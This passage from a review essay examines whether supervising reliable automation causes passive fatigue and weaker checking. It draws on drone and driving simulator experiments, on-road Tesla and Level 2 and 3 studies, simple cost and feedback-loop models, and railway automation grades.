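The loop has four links. Automation lowers engagement, and a less engaged supervisor checks less. Unchecked automation then seems faultless, and a tired supervisor hands over more of the work to it. The last two links would each lead the supervisor to do less, which would lower engagement again.

Saxby's randomised comparison of automated and normal driving provides experimental evidence for the first link. But this does not mean that more reliable automation lowers engagement further. Wohleber (2019) tested that idea in *Vigilance and Automation* with 131 psychology students, who each supervised four simulated drones for two hours.

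The simulation planned the drones' routes and recommended answers for two surveillance tasks. In one, participants counted green diamonds among other green shapes on a map. In the other, they checked whether the computer had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, then authorised or refused a strike. Friendly tanks looked only slightly different. The computer's recommendations were right 86.7 percent of the time for one group and 60 percent for the other. Participants had 20 or 30 seconds to accept or change each recommendation. These tasks and several minor ones together needed attention about twice a minute.

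Engagement fell by about 1.3 standard deviations over the two hours, without any rise in distress. This resembles passive fatigue, even though the participants had regular work to do. The more reliable automation left less to correct and reduced workload from about 40 to 32 on a 100-point scale, but it did not significantly change the loss of engagement. The work may have been far too undemanding to keep either group interested.

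The evidence for the second link, from low engagement to weaker checking, is mostly correlational. In ordinary laboratory vigilance tasks, more engaged people tend to detect more signals. Less engaged drone supervisors neglected more of the diamond images in the second hour, letting them expire unopened. A supervisor one standard deviation lower in engagement neglected about a quarter of a standard deviation more images (standardised coefficient −0.24).

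But engagement did not predict accuracy on the tank task. Wohleber's team had expected it to matter most there, because the tanks were harder to judge and should have required more attention. Distress predicted neglect at least as well as engagement did, since distressed people neglected more images of both kinds.

It is also unclear whether disengagement came before poor performance or after it. Participants reported their engagement after the mission, when they already knew roughly how well they had done, so people who had let many images expire may have felt disengaged as a result. To test the link properly, researchers would have to change engagement while keeping the task the same, for instance by telling only some participants a convincing story about why the mission matters. The texting experiment that Matthews describes came closest to separating engagement from performance, since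 texting lowered engagement but made people respond faster in an emergency.

Drivers whose vigilance has declined are also likely to stop monitoring and turn to activities unrelated to driving, according to Chong and Baldwin. This could make a modest decline much worse, because a driver reading a message checks nothing. Most laboratory experiments prevent this distraction by taking away participants' phones.

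### Reliability as a reason not to look

Supervisors might check a reliable machine less without being tired, because each look is less likely to find a failure.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied this in a simple flight simulation. Twenty-four people kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while the computer watched four gauges for malfunctions and corrected the ones it caught. Participants had to catch the rest. There were 16 malfunctions in every 10 minutes. For some people, the computer caught the same number each time, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For others, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes.

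People whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of its failures, while those with constant reliability did much worse. The researchers attributed the constant group's worse performance to complacency. They thought people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and stop questioning it, whereas inconsistent automation keeps them open-minded. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

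Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In the 1992 report, people whose automation always caught 14 malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose automation always caught 9. Within this range, the consistency of the automation's reliability affected checking, but its level did not. These results are narrower than the idea that reliable automation makes people complacent, for which the 1993 study became a standard reference.

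The range was also far below the reliability of a modern automated car, which can go for hours without needing its driver. Even the better automation failed twice every 10 minutes. Reliability may have a larger effect when failures are so rare that a supervisor can go a whole shift without one.

When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability had no effect. In the main experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so they had good reason to look away from the gauges. These experiments are good evidence that busy operators neglect a machine they trust. Idle supervisors growing tired of watching a machine is a separate problem, and the experiments are, if anything, evidence against it, although frequent failures may have kept the idle supervisors alert.

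In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. An operator watching several things should look less often at those that rarely go wrong, so even one who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens. Researchers can therefore call an operator complacent only if the operator checks less often than the best possible strategy requires.

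A simple model illustrates the argument. Suppose that each check costs *c*, failures occur *f* times a minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs *k*. If the operator checks every *T* minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is then

*c*/*T* + *fkT*/2

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / *fk*)

With invented values of *c* = 1, *k* = 50 and one failure every 100 minutes, the best interval between checks is √(2 / 0.5) = 2 minutes. If failures become ten times rarer, the best interval rises to √(2 / 0.05) ≈ 6.3 minutes. An operator who had learned this would correctly check about a third as often.

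Under the same model, the argument is weaker for cars. A fault in a slow chemical process may be harmless for several minutes, but a driver heading for a stopped lorry has only seconds to react. If delay is 10,000 times as harmful (*k* = 500,000), the best interval between checks is about 4 seconds, even with the rarer failures. A driver who looks away for a minute is therefore checking too rarely, even in a car that reliable.

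*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of test to earlier data from a flight simulation. In its more detailed model, the best strategy was the same at every level of reliability, so reliable automation did not justify looking less. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the best strategy, but they improved over time. Complacency should get worse as people learn to trust the machine, so the paper concludes that their poor monitoring was probably not complacency.

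Improved reliability can make up for a large decline in checking, so that fewer failures go unnoticed overall. If a machine gets 100 of 1,000 events wrong and its supervisor catches 80 percent of the errors, 20 get through. If a better machine makes only 10 errors over the same number of events, at most 10 can get through, even if the supervisor never looks. The remaining errors may be more serious, however, because neither the machine nor the supervisor is equipped to handle them.

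### When failures go unseen

If a supervisor who checks less also sees fewer failures, the machine will seem more reliable than it is, which gives the supervisor a reason to check even less. This third link would let complacency grow without any change in the machine. None of these experiments tested it, though it sounds almost self-evident.

Whether the decay feeds on itself depends on how people count errors. Suppose a machine gets 10 of 100 jobs wrong and the supervisor checks 20 of them at random. On average, the supervisor finds 2 errors. A supervisor who divides those 2 errors by the 20 jobs checked will correctly estimate the machine's reliability at 90 percent, but one who assumes the 80 unchecked jobs went well will estimate it at 98 percent.

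Chance adds to the problem when supervisors check few jobs. If each check has a 10 percent chance of finding an error, the probability of finding none is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent after 20 checks, but 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent after only 5.

This link could have arisen in Parasuraman's simulation, because an unnoticed malfunction disappeared after 10 seconds and participants who missed one may never have known. Asking participants every 10 minutes how often the computer failed could have tested whether those who missed the most failures also thought it was the most reliable. On the road, the link is probably weaker for serious failures, since drivers soon notice when the car drifts out of its lane. They could easily miss minor failures, such as the car braking a little late.

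Limited evidence suggests that an apparently faultless machine encourages people to stop paying attention. *Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering* describes a 2015 aviation study by Casner and Schooler, which found no significant correlation between automation and mind-wandering in 16-minute sessions. But people's minds seemed to wander more when everything appeared to be under control. If so, supervisors' attention depends on how well they think things are going, and the failures they miss would help keep that impression favourable.

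### Whether tired people hand over more

Tired supervisors might use automation to save effort, and then have even less to do. *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, by Neubauer and colleagues (2012), compared drivers who could switch on full automation during a monotonous 35-minute drive with drivers who had to drive manually throughout. In the last five minutes, automation was unavailable and everyone had to respond to an emergency.

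Drivers who were tired before the drive were more likely to switch the automation on, but fatigue and stress were no lower in the group that had the option. Distress increased among people who used the automation, especially those prone to fatigue. In the emergency, the group with the option started steering later than the manual group.

These findings could describe part of a vicious circle in which tired drivers choose automation and then feel worse. The researchers randomly assigned people to have the option of automation or not, so the option probably caused the slower steering. But drivers who had the option decided for themselves whether to use it, and those who did may have been heading for a worse drive anyway. The study also measured whether drivers chose to hand over the driving, not whether they checked less once the automation was on.

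Before the experiment, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2010) had already concluded from a review of three simulator studies, in *Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle*, that letting drivers control the automation would not protect them. It had seemed reasonable to expect that it would, since drivers could decide when they needed a rest or something to do, but they may be poor judges of what will make them less tired. Switching on the automation relieves them of steering immediately, while any loss of alertness comes later and is harder to notice.

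The drone experiment tested the same link over a longer period and found the opposite. In the tank task, supervisors accepted fewer of the computer's recommendations as the two hours went on, especially when the automation was unreliable. At first they accepted more than the computer's accuracy justified, and by the end they accepted too few. Wohleber and colleagues had predicted that supervisors would accept more recommendations as they tired, because accepting is easier than working out the answer. The diamond task showed no clear trend. Engagement was unrelated to how often people accepted the advice.

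The researchers suggest that judging the computer's advice is itself a task, and that tired people stopped doing it. They checked the automation less, as the loop requires, but because they ignored it rather than because they trusted it. *Dangerous intersections?* (Matthews, Neubauer and colleagues, 2019) accordingly lists poorer use of automation among the effects of passive fatigue in drone operators.

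Another possibility is that people simply made more mistakes. A tired operator who judges the tanks independently, and often wrongly, will disagree with a good computer more often. If the computer is right with probability *r* and the operator with probability *p*, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)

If the operator's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent, agreement with the reliable computer (*r* = 0.867) falls from about 79 to 65 percent, but agreement with the unreliable one (*r* = 0.60) falls only from about 58 to 54 percent. In the experiment, acceptance fell more for the unreliable computer, so lower accuracy alone cannot explain the result. Participants may also have gradually learned how bad that computer's advice was, which would be sensible and unrelated to fatigue.

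In the tank task, accuracy with unreliable automation was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell for about an hour, and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The reliable group showed a milder version of this pattern, so neither group followed the usual vigilance decrement. Participants could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a final effort. If so, they were still able to check after nearly two hours of growing fatigue.

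### When a loop levels off and when it runs away

A loop does not have to spiral out of control. Whether it does depends on how strongly each step affects the next. Let *x* be the loss of engagement in a given 10-minute period and *y* the loss of checking, both in points from 0 to 100. Two equations then describe the loop:

*y* = *a* × *x*

next *x* = *d* + *b* × *y*

Here *d* is the loss of engagement caused directly by having little to do. The number *a* is how much checking falls for each point of lost engagement. The number *b* is how much engagement falls for each point of lost checking, whether because the supervisor has less to do, trusts the machine more or hands over more work. Putting the two together gives

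next *x* = *d* + *g* × *x*, where *g* = *a* × *b*

If *g* is below 1, each round adds less loss than the one before, and the total levels off at *d* / (1 − *g*). If *g* is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until no engagement is left. The table uses invented numbers for illustration, with *d* set to 10 and *a* to 0.8.

| Period | No loop (*b* = 0, *g* = 0) | Weak loop (*b* = 0.5, *g* = 0.4) | Strong loop (*b* = 1.5, *g* = 1.2) |
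|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| 3 | 10 | 15.6 | 36 |
| 4 | 10 | 16.2 | 54 |
| 5 | 10 | 16.5 | 74 |
| 6 | 10 | 16.6 | 99 |

With the weak loop, the loss levels off at 10 / 0.6 ≈ 16.7 points. This is about two thirds larger than it would be without the loop, but the supervisor is hardly worse after an hour than after half an hour. The strong loop eliminates nearly all engagement within the hour.

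The experimental results do not match what a strong loop would produce. In the 2019 hazard study, detection fell after the first 10 minutes but did not change significantly between the later periods. Saxby's supervisors also seem to have lost engagement quickly at first and then more slowly. The drone supervisors recovered at the end. These results would fit a weak loop, but they would also fit no loop, since people could lose engagement quickly for other reasons and then settle.

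The drone results also allow a very rough estimate of the loop's strength. Suppose the coefficient of 0.24 between engagement and neglect is entirely causal, and that losing one standard deviation of checking lowers engagement by a full standard deviation, which is probably generous. Then *g* = 0.24, and the loop multiplies the original loss by 1 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 1.3. The true *g* could be higher because questionnaires are imprecise and because differences between people may not reflect what happens within one person over time. It could be zero if engagement does not affect checking.

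A decline that kept accelerating would not prove that the loop exists either, because sleepiness can increase through a long watch, which in the model would raise *d* from one period to the next. Beyond about an hour, it would be hard to tell the effect of a strong loop from that of increasing sleepiness.

An experiment could test the loop by holding checking steady. One group would supervise as usual, while another would have to look at a particular instrument every minute and report what it showed. If poor checking lowers engagement, the second group should stay more engaged. But having any regular task might also keep people engaged, so a third group would need an equally frequent task unrelated to the automation. The results would suggest that checking itself keeps people engaged only if the second group stayed more engaged than the third.

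No study seems to have measured engagement, fatigue and checking repeatedly in the same people during one watch. Wohleber's team measured performance in eight periods but engagement only before and after the mission. Neubauer's team also assessed people's state only before and after the drive. Scanlon's team followed eye closure, brain activity and responses to parked cars through the hour, but not engagement. Researchers could ask for a one-word rating of engagement every five minutes and use an eye tracker to record each look at the road and instruments. They could then see whether checking falls before engagement falls further or only afterwards. The questions would interrupt the monotony, so a comparison group would have to complete the same watch without them.

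## What happens on real roads

Drivers have more to look at on real roads than in a simulator, and a lapse in attention could be fatal. If supervising automation still tires people there, the case for passive fatigue is much stronger. The road studies conflict, however, partly because researchers can interpret their main measure in two opposite ways.

### Slow responses with two possible causes

*80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* (Biondi, Lohani and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the clearest road evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers tested young adults in a Tesla Model S on a quiet interstate in Utah. Participants drove 63 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and returned without it, or did the reverse. Each drive would have taken about 50 minutes at the speed limit. Every five minutes, a device on the driver's arm vibrated, and the driver pressed a button and then reported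 whether their mind had been wandering.

Drivers took an average of 1,068 milliseconds to press the button with Autopilot and 879 milliseconds in manual driving. Their hearts also beat more slowly (72 beats a minute instead of 75) and less regularly with Autopilot, as happens when people relax. Videos showed participants yawning or struggling to keep their eyes open. Yet they reported about the same amount of mind-wandering in both modes. Biondi and colleagues suspect that underload made them poor judges of their own state.

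The researchers had usable response times from only 18 drivers and heart recordings from only 12, and each driver felt only about ten vibrations per drive. Steering takes some physical effort, so a driver's heart might slow a little when the car takes over, even if the driver is just as alert. The paper reports no test of whether responses slowed as the drive went on.

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), found much smaller differences. The study, done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, tested 71 drivers aged 21 to 64, who each drove up to four Level 2 cars (a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo), in 192 sessions in total. In each session they drove a busy, fairly straight interstate and a quieter, winding one, with automation in one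 direction and without it in the other. Each of these drives took about 20 minutes, and the vibrations came every three to five seconds.

Drivers again responded more slowly with automation, but only by 11 milliseconds (486 instead of 474). Strayer and colleagues interpreted the delay in the opposite way from Biondi's team. They thought drivers were watching the car and the road more closely, and so had less attention left for the vibrations.

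The detection-response task alone cannot show who is right, but most other measures should move one way if arousal falls and the other way if it rises. The table compares automation with manual driving, showing what Strayer and colleagues expected in each case and what the two studies found.

| Measure | If arousal falls | If arousal rises | Biondi and colleagues (2018) | Strayer and colleagues (2020) |
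|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | slower | slower | slower | slightly slower |
| Hit rate | lower | lower | almost perfect in both modes | slightly lower |
| Heart rate | lower | higher | lower | no clear difference |
| Heart rate variability | higher | lower | higher | no clear difference |
| Alpha power | higher | lower | not reported | slightly lower |
| Nervousness | lower | higher | not measured | higher |
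| Excitement | lower | higher | not measured | higher |
| Inattention | higher | lower | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The 2018 results are consistent with low arousal. The 2020 results lean towards higher arousal, but automation explained at most 2.7 percent of the variation in any measure. Nervousness, for example, rose only from 1.68 to 1.86 on a five-point scale. That study was large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect that explained 0.5 percent of the variation, so it probably would have detected a large drop in arousal.

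The difference in alpha power was barely significant (*p* = .049), and a separate analysis did not reproduce it. McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023), in *This is your brain on autopilot*, evidently used the same recordings, since the numbers of drivers and sessions, the cars and the roads all match. They found no detectable effect of automation on alpha power or on theta power at the front of the head. Their Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, favoured no effect on either. The safest conclusion is that automation changed these drivers' arousal very little.

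### Whether responses get worse during a drive

An average over a whole drive can hide a decline. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (2023), Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues divided each drive into eight consecutive periods and compared response times across them. Performance declined over time, more steeply with partial automation. Passive fatigue would produce this pattern, but a fixed difference between steering and supervising would not.

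This seems to contradict the EEG results, but both papers probably describe the same drives. They involve the same four car models, driven both manually and with automation, and McDonnell is an author of both. Responses were slowest in the Volvo in both the 2023 paper and the AAA Foundation's 2020 report. In the 2020 report, they averaged 512 milliseconds in the Volvo, compared with 464 to 475 in the other cars.

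If the drives are the same, the steeper decline is not independent evidence to set against McDonnell's. It would also have to be small. The average difference between the modes in the 2020 report was 11 milliseconds, so a gap that began at zero and grew steadily would reach only about

2 × 11 = 22 milliseconds

by the end of the drive. It could have been larger only if drivers began by responding faster with automation than without it, or if the slowing was concentrated at the end. McDonnell and colleagues averaged brain activity over each drive, so they could have missed a change of this kind.

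*Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) also reports on 71 drivers in these four cars, and offers another reason why the measures might disagree. Heart rate, alpha power and detection responses were each fairly consistent from one session to the next but correlated only weakly with one another. A driver's responses may therefore slow without any matching change in heart rate or brain activity.

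Alpha power was the most consistent measure, with a reliability of .96 on a scale from 0 to 1. This mostly means that the same people had strong alpha activity every time. It does not show that alpha power detects a drop in one person's alertness well, and a measure dominated by stable differences between people might even detect it poorly.

### How hard supervising feels

Drivers generally report less workload with automation, but the reduction is smaller if they still have to watch the road. Joost de Winter and colleagues reviewed 32 studies in 2014, most of them in simulators. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) report in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* that workload ratings in the review were on average 21 percent lower with automation than in manual driving, but only 13.5 percent lower in the conditions that resembled Level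 2.

Stapel and colleagues studied workload on Dutch motorways. Eight of their 16 participants owned Teslas and had used Autopilot, and the other eight had never used driving automation. Each person drove a Tesla with and without Autopilot on Amsterdam's busy ring road and on a quiet, straight motorway. Each condition lasted about ten minutes, and in the second half the driver pressed a button whenever a tone sounded.

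The owners rated their workload 23 points lower on a 100-point scale when Autopilot was on, while the newcomers' ratings fell by only 2 points. But across both groups, drivers responded to the tones 38 milliseconds more slowly with Autopilot, so the owners did not seem to have more attention to spare, even though they felt supervising was easier than driving.

Stapel and colleagues argue that underload did not cause the slower responses. Drivers were no sleepier with Autopilot, and their responses did not slow down over time. Autopilot also delayed responses more on the ring road (64 milliseconds) than on the quiet motorway (13 milliseconds), where underload should do more harm, though this difference fell just short of significance (*p* = .065). On the quiet motorway, the six owners with usable data responded slightly faster with Autopilot (379 milliseconds) than without it (386 milliseconds).

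Extra work is therefore the better explanation for these drives, since a supervisor in heavy traffic has to follow both the other cars and how the automation responds to them. The experiment provides little evidence about passive fatigue, which could hardly develop in ten minutes. The owners' low ratings may partly reflect their enthusiasm, because the researchers recruited them through a Tesla forum. If owners do underestimate how much attention supervising takes, they may be too willing to do something else at the same time.

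Longer drives on British motorways produced a pattern closer to passive fatigue. In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) had nine test drivers from a car company use Autopilot to follow another car on two 32-minute drives. The drivers rated their workload at only 19 out of 100, and both workload and heart rate fell over time. Stapel and colleagues describe an earlier report, apparently of the same drives, in which task engagement, measured with the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, also fell.

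Saxby's team found low workload and falling engagement in simulators. But Heikoop and colleagues had no manual drives for comparison, and they think their drivers were getting used to the car and the experiment. The nine drivers were in an unfamiliar Tesla with a safety driver beside them, so they may well have been tense at first and then relaxed.

First-time users can also find automation more demanding than manual driving. In a 2016 road study by Banks and Stanton, drivers' median workload rating was 42 percent with a prototype system and 27 percent when driving manually. They used the automation for only nine minutes and answered interview questions during the drive.

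### What changes with practice

Most of the drivers in the Utah studies were using Level 2 automation for the first time, and novelty may have kept them alert. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) therefore tested 30 newcomers before and after six to eight weeks of commuting in a Level 2 car. They published the results in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, another report for the AAA Foundation. *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0* (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) describes the same test sessions.

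In the first session, automation slowed responses by 45 milliseconds on the straighter interstate and by 48 on the winding one. After the weeks of practice, the delay fell to 20 milliseconds on the straighter road but was still 45 on the winding one. EEG again showed no effect of automation, before or after practice.

Low alertness probably didn't cause the slow responses, because that would mean weeks of routine had made drivers more alert. Supervising had probably just become less demanding as they learned how the car behaved. Strayer and colleagues conclude that practised drivers paid less attention to driving on the easier road. That could still be an early step towards underload, because a driver who goes from being too busy to being too idle should pass through a stage of fast responses in between.

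The commutes show how people behave without a researcher in the car. On one randomly chosen day a week, drivers had to leave the automation off. Cameras filmed them, and coders who did not know whether the automation was on looked for signs of fatigue such as yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding.

Drivers showed more signs of fatigue with automation than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not significantly more than on days when they had to drive manually. The choice of comparison matters because drivers used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when they were probably more alert anyway.

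A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that a 60-minute commute has 36 easy minutes and 24 difficult ones. The driver shows signs of fatigue for 4 percent of the easy time and 1 percent of the difficult time, whether or not the automation is on. If the driver uses automation for 90 percent of the easy minutes and 30 percent of the difficult ones, the share of time with signs of fatigue is

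automation on: (32.4 × 4% + 7.2 × 1%) / 39.6 ≈ 3.5%

automation off by choice: (3.6 × 4% + 16.8 × 1%) / 20.4 ≈ 1.5%

day without automation: (36 × 4% + 24 × 1%) / 60 = 2.8%

Automation seems to more than double fatigue in the first comparison, even though it has no effect in this example. The comparison with the day without automation is better but still slightly biased, because that day includes all the difficult minutes. The fairest test would compare whole days when drivers could use automation with whole days when they could not.

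The cars also issued more and more warnings over the weeks. Most of the cars did this when the driver put too little force on the steering wheel, so drivers were probably supervising less strictly. They handled their phones more too, but this increase was similar with and without automation, so they may simply have become more comfortable in a borrowed car with a camera in it.

Six weeks may be too short for the full effect. The 2020 AAA Foundation report describes research by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which people who had borrowed a car for a month stayed watchful when assistance systems were on, while owners were more likely to do something distracting. Stapel and colleagues also cite a 2018 road study by Solís-Marcos, Ahlström and Kircher, in which owners of a Level 2 Volvo took longer glances at a side task when the automation was on, but newcomers did not. These findings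 suggest that checking weakens with experience, but trust could explain them without fatigue.

### When the driver does not have to watch

Level 3 cars let researchers separate the effects of having little to do from those of having to watch. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) compared Level 3, Level 2 and manual driving on a test track in Stuttgart. Twenty-three adults took a 17-minute ride in each mode, in varying order. The car, a prototype based on a Volkswagen Golf, drove round a two-kilometre loop at 50 km/h, slowing to 20 km/h in the curves. For the Level 2 ride, the researchers told participants to supervise the car constantly and intervene if it failed. For the Level 3 ride, they said the car would ask for help in advance if it needed any.

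Participants rated their workload 11 points lower at Level 3 than at Level 2, and 14 points lower than in manual driving. Workload at Level 2 was therefore about 3 points lower than in manual driving, which was not a significant difference. Participants were also 0.8 points sleepier on the Karolinska sleepiness scale at Level 3 than in manual driving. Their alpha power was higher and their theta power lower, which the researchers interpret as more drowsiness and less mental work.

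Figalová and colleagues write in their abstract that sleepiness was higher at Level 3 than in both Level 2 and manual driving, but their detailed results show a significant difference only between Level 3 and manual driving. It is therefore unclear whether having to supervise the automation at Level 2 kept people more awake.

Even so, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that monitoring causes the fatigue. Only the people with no duty to monitor became measurably sleepier than manual drivers, which suggests that doing too little may be enough. Vogelpohl's simulator drivers, who also didn't need to watch constantly, dozed off too. De Winter's review is consistent with this, since workload fell less in the Level 2 conditions, where watching still gave drivers something to do.

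Watching the road might gradually wear people out, as depletion theory predicts, but 17 minutes may be too short to show it. The participants also never faced an emergency, so the experiment shows that their state changed, not that their driving got worse. And few people in a real Level 3 car would stare at the road if they were free to pick up a phone.

The same loss of alertness is more dangerous at Level 2 than at Level 3, because a Level 2 car may give no warning before the driver has to act. Even if underload alone causes the drowsiness, how dangerous it is depends on whether the driver has to monitor the road.

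### Rested drivers and tired drivers

Passive fatigue, unlike sleepiness, should also affect rested drivers in the daytime. Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, tested this on a Swedish motorway with 89 drivers. The participants drove manually and with Level 2 automation, both in the daytime after a full night's sleep and at night after being awake since early morning. The drives lasted about two hours, according to ANT Neuro, which made the study's EEG equipment.

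Overall, partial automation made drivers slightly sleepier by their own ratings. They also blinked for longer and had smaller pupils, slower heart rates, and higher alpha and theta power. But Ahlström and colleagues found that the higher sleepiness came mainly from the night drives. In the daytime, automation had little or no harmful effect on fatigue.

This is some of the strongest road evidence against passive fatigue as a separate state. The drives were longer than in nearly all the simulator experiments, and the researchers used several measures that should have detected a drop in arousal. The results fit the simpler explanation that automation mainly brings out existing sleepiness.

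The daytime result does not rule out the hypothesis. The researchers were studying how sleepiness develops, and most of their measures were of sleepiness and arousal. These might not have detected a driver who was wide awake but no longer interested in the road. A test of whether drivers still noticed hazards might have given a different result.

The night results matter for safety, whatever the state is called. Drivers may be most tempted to use automation when they are already tired, as Neubauer's simulator drivers were, and that seems to be when automation increases their sleepiness most.

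### Why the results conflict

The drivers in Biondi's 2018 study had almost ideal conditions for passive fatigue. They drove for more than twice as long as those in the 2020 study, on a road that carried about 9,000 vehicles a day, or roughly six a minute in both directions combined. The researchers spaced the vibrations five minutes apart to avoid disturbing natural changes in arousal. The vibrations in the 2020 study were far more frequent, which may have kept drivers alert. Nearly everyone in both studies was new to Level 2 automation, so novelty does not explain the difference between them.

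Two hours of daytime driving had little effect on Ahlström's participants, so the length of the drive cannot be the whole explanation either. The type of road probably matters too. In a pilot study for their 2020 report, Strayer and colleagues tested drivers on a very straight, quiet stretch of interstate west of Salt Lake City, apparently the road that Biondi's participants had used. Drivers were less engaged there than on the two main routes, but even there Strayer and colleagues saw no sign that automation made drivers disengage.

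Simulated roads tend to be emptier than real ones. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, reviewed 69 tasks used to study vigilance in driving. Where driving itself was the vigilance task, other traffic was present in 91 percent of road tasks but only 48 percent of simulator tasks. Participants had to keep to a fixed speed or lane position in 74 percent of the simulator tasks and 36 percent of the road tasks. A simulator may therefore exaggerate underload by removing most of what a driver normally has to think about. People also tend to become sleepier in a simulator than on a real motorway, even when they are steering.

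Only 21 percent of the driving tasks in the review had a reported signal rate. If frequent signals keep people alert, the missing rates make it hard to tell whether two studies have conflicting findings about automation or just used different signal rates.

Real danger gives drivers another reason to keep watching. Stapel and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Eriksson, Banks and Stanton in which drivers took back control about 1.5 seconds sooner on the road than in a simulator. The road drivers had used driving automation before and the simulator drivers had not, so the difference may be due to experience rather than danger.

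A researcher or safety driver sat in the car during the controlled drives on public roads, which probably made drivers more attentive, since few people would nod off or pick up a phone in front of an observer. But the 2020 study also banned music, phones and open windows, which are ordinary ways of staying awake, and this may have made its drivers drowsier than usual. The commute videos avoided both problems, and they did not show a clear increase in fatigue.

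The road studies suggest that Level 2 automation has little effect on a rested driver in the first 20 minutes or so, at least when there is traffic to watch or a frequent signal to respond to. It seems more likely to cause trouble on long, empty roads and at night. The evidence about empty roads depends heavily on one experiment, which was much smaller than the one on night driving.

Even if automation makes drivers sleepier, it may not cause more crashes. Ahlström points out in an interview with ANT Neuro that systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance may prevent some of the crashes a sleepy driver would have. Crash statistics are inconclusive. According to the 2020 AAA Foundation report, the American road safety regulator estimated in 2017 that Teslas with automatic steering were 40 percent less likely to crash, but a 2019 reanalysis corrected several problems in the method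 and found a higher risk. Tesla's own figures show fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on, but they don't adjust for road type.

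## Supervising trains, aircraft, drones and AI agents

Train drivers, pilots and drone operators also watch over machines that mostly work, and programmers increasingly supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. If watching reliable automation causes passive fatigue, these people should experience it too. Their jobs give them very different amounts to do, so comparing them may show what kind of work causes the fatigue.

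### Trains that control their own speed

ERA (2022), the European Union's railway agency, describes four grades of train automation. At grade 1, the driver controls the speed while a protection system checks that the train keeps to the limits. At grade 2, the train controls its own speed, but the driver stays in the cab, watches the instruments and the track, and remains responsible for safety. At grade 3, the cab has no driver, but an attendant travels on the train. At grade 4, the train runs with no staff on board.

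The driver of a grade 2 train must watch continuously but rarely has to act, much like the driver of a Level 2 car. Rails already steer the train, so automatic speed control removes most of the remaining driving.

In *From GoA2 to Remote Operation. Workplaces in highly automated rail*, Naumann and Brandenburger (2021) propose a new job, the train operator, who supervises driverless trains from a control room. When a train reaches the limits of its automation, it sends a request for help, and the operator diagnoses the fault or drives the train remotely. Between requests, the operator plans, communicates and monitors traffic in the area.

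Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019) compared these jobs in a simulator study for the German Aerospace Center, *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*. Thirty-two professional train drivers each worked at one grade of automation for a simulated two-hour period. They rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale before and after, and their workload on the NASA Task Load Index. Sleepiness increased over the two hours. Drivers at the intermediate grade were sleepier than those working as remote operators at the high grade, who reported a higher workload.

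In Figalová's test-track study, by contrast, people were sleepiest at the highest level of automation. The results probably differ because the higher grade of train automation came with a new job, while Figalová's Level 3 participants just sat in the car. Both results fit the view that people become sleepy when they have too little to do, whatever the level of automation.

The train study does not show which part of the operator's job helped. Remote operators had more work and more variety, and they did not have to watch one track continuously. Any of these could have kept them awake. The researchers also measured fatigue with a sleepiness scale, so they could not distinguish passive fatigue from ordinary sleepiness.

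Brandenburger's thesis, *Remote Control of Automation* (2021), attributes the difference mainly to monotony. It draws on several laboratory studies of professional drivers at three grades of automation. Intermediate automation combined with increasing monotony worsened workload, fatigue and the handling of failures. Remote operation at the high grades was less monotonous and improved all three.

The evidence about performance seems weaker than the evidence about fatigue. Brandenburger, writing for ERA, describes reactions at the higher grades as only "supposedly" quicker. The accompanying chart mixes observed effects with hypothesized ones and omits performance at grade 3 because the studies had no comparable measure.

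### How much work train staff want

In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues supplemented the NASA Task Load Index with a questionnaire to find out when work becomes too light. A score of 100 on the questionnaire marks the workload that a person considers ideal. Lower scores mean too little work, and higher scores mean too much.

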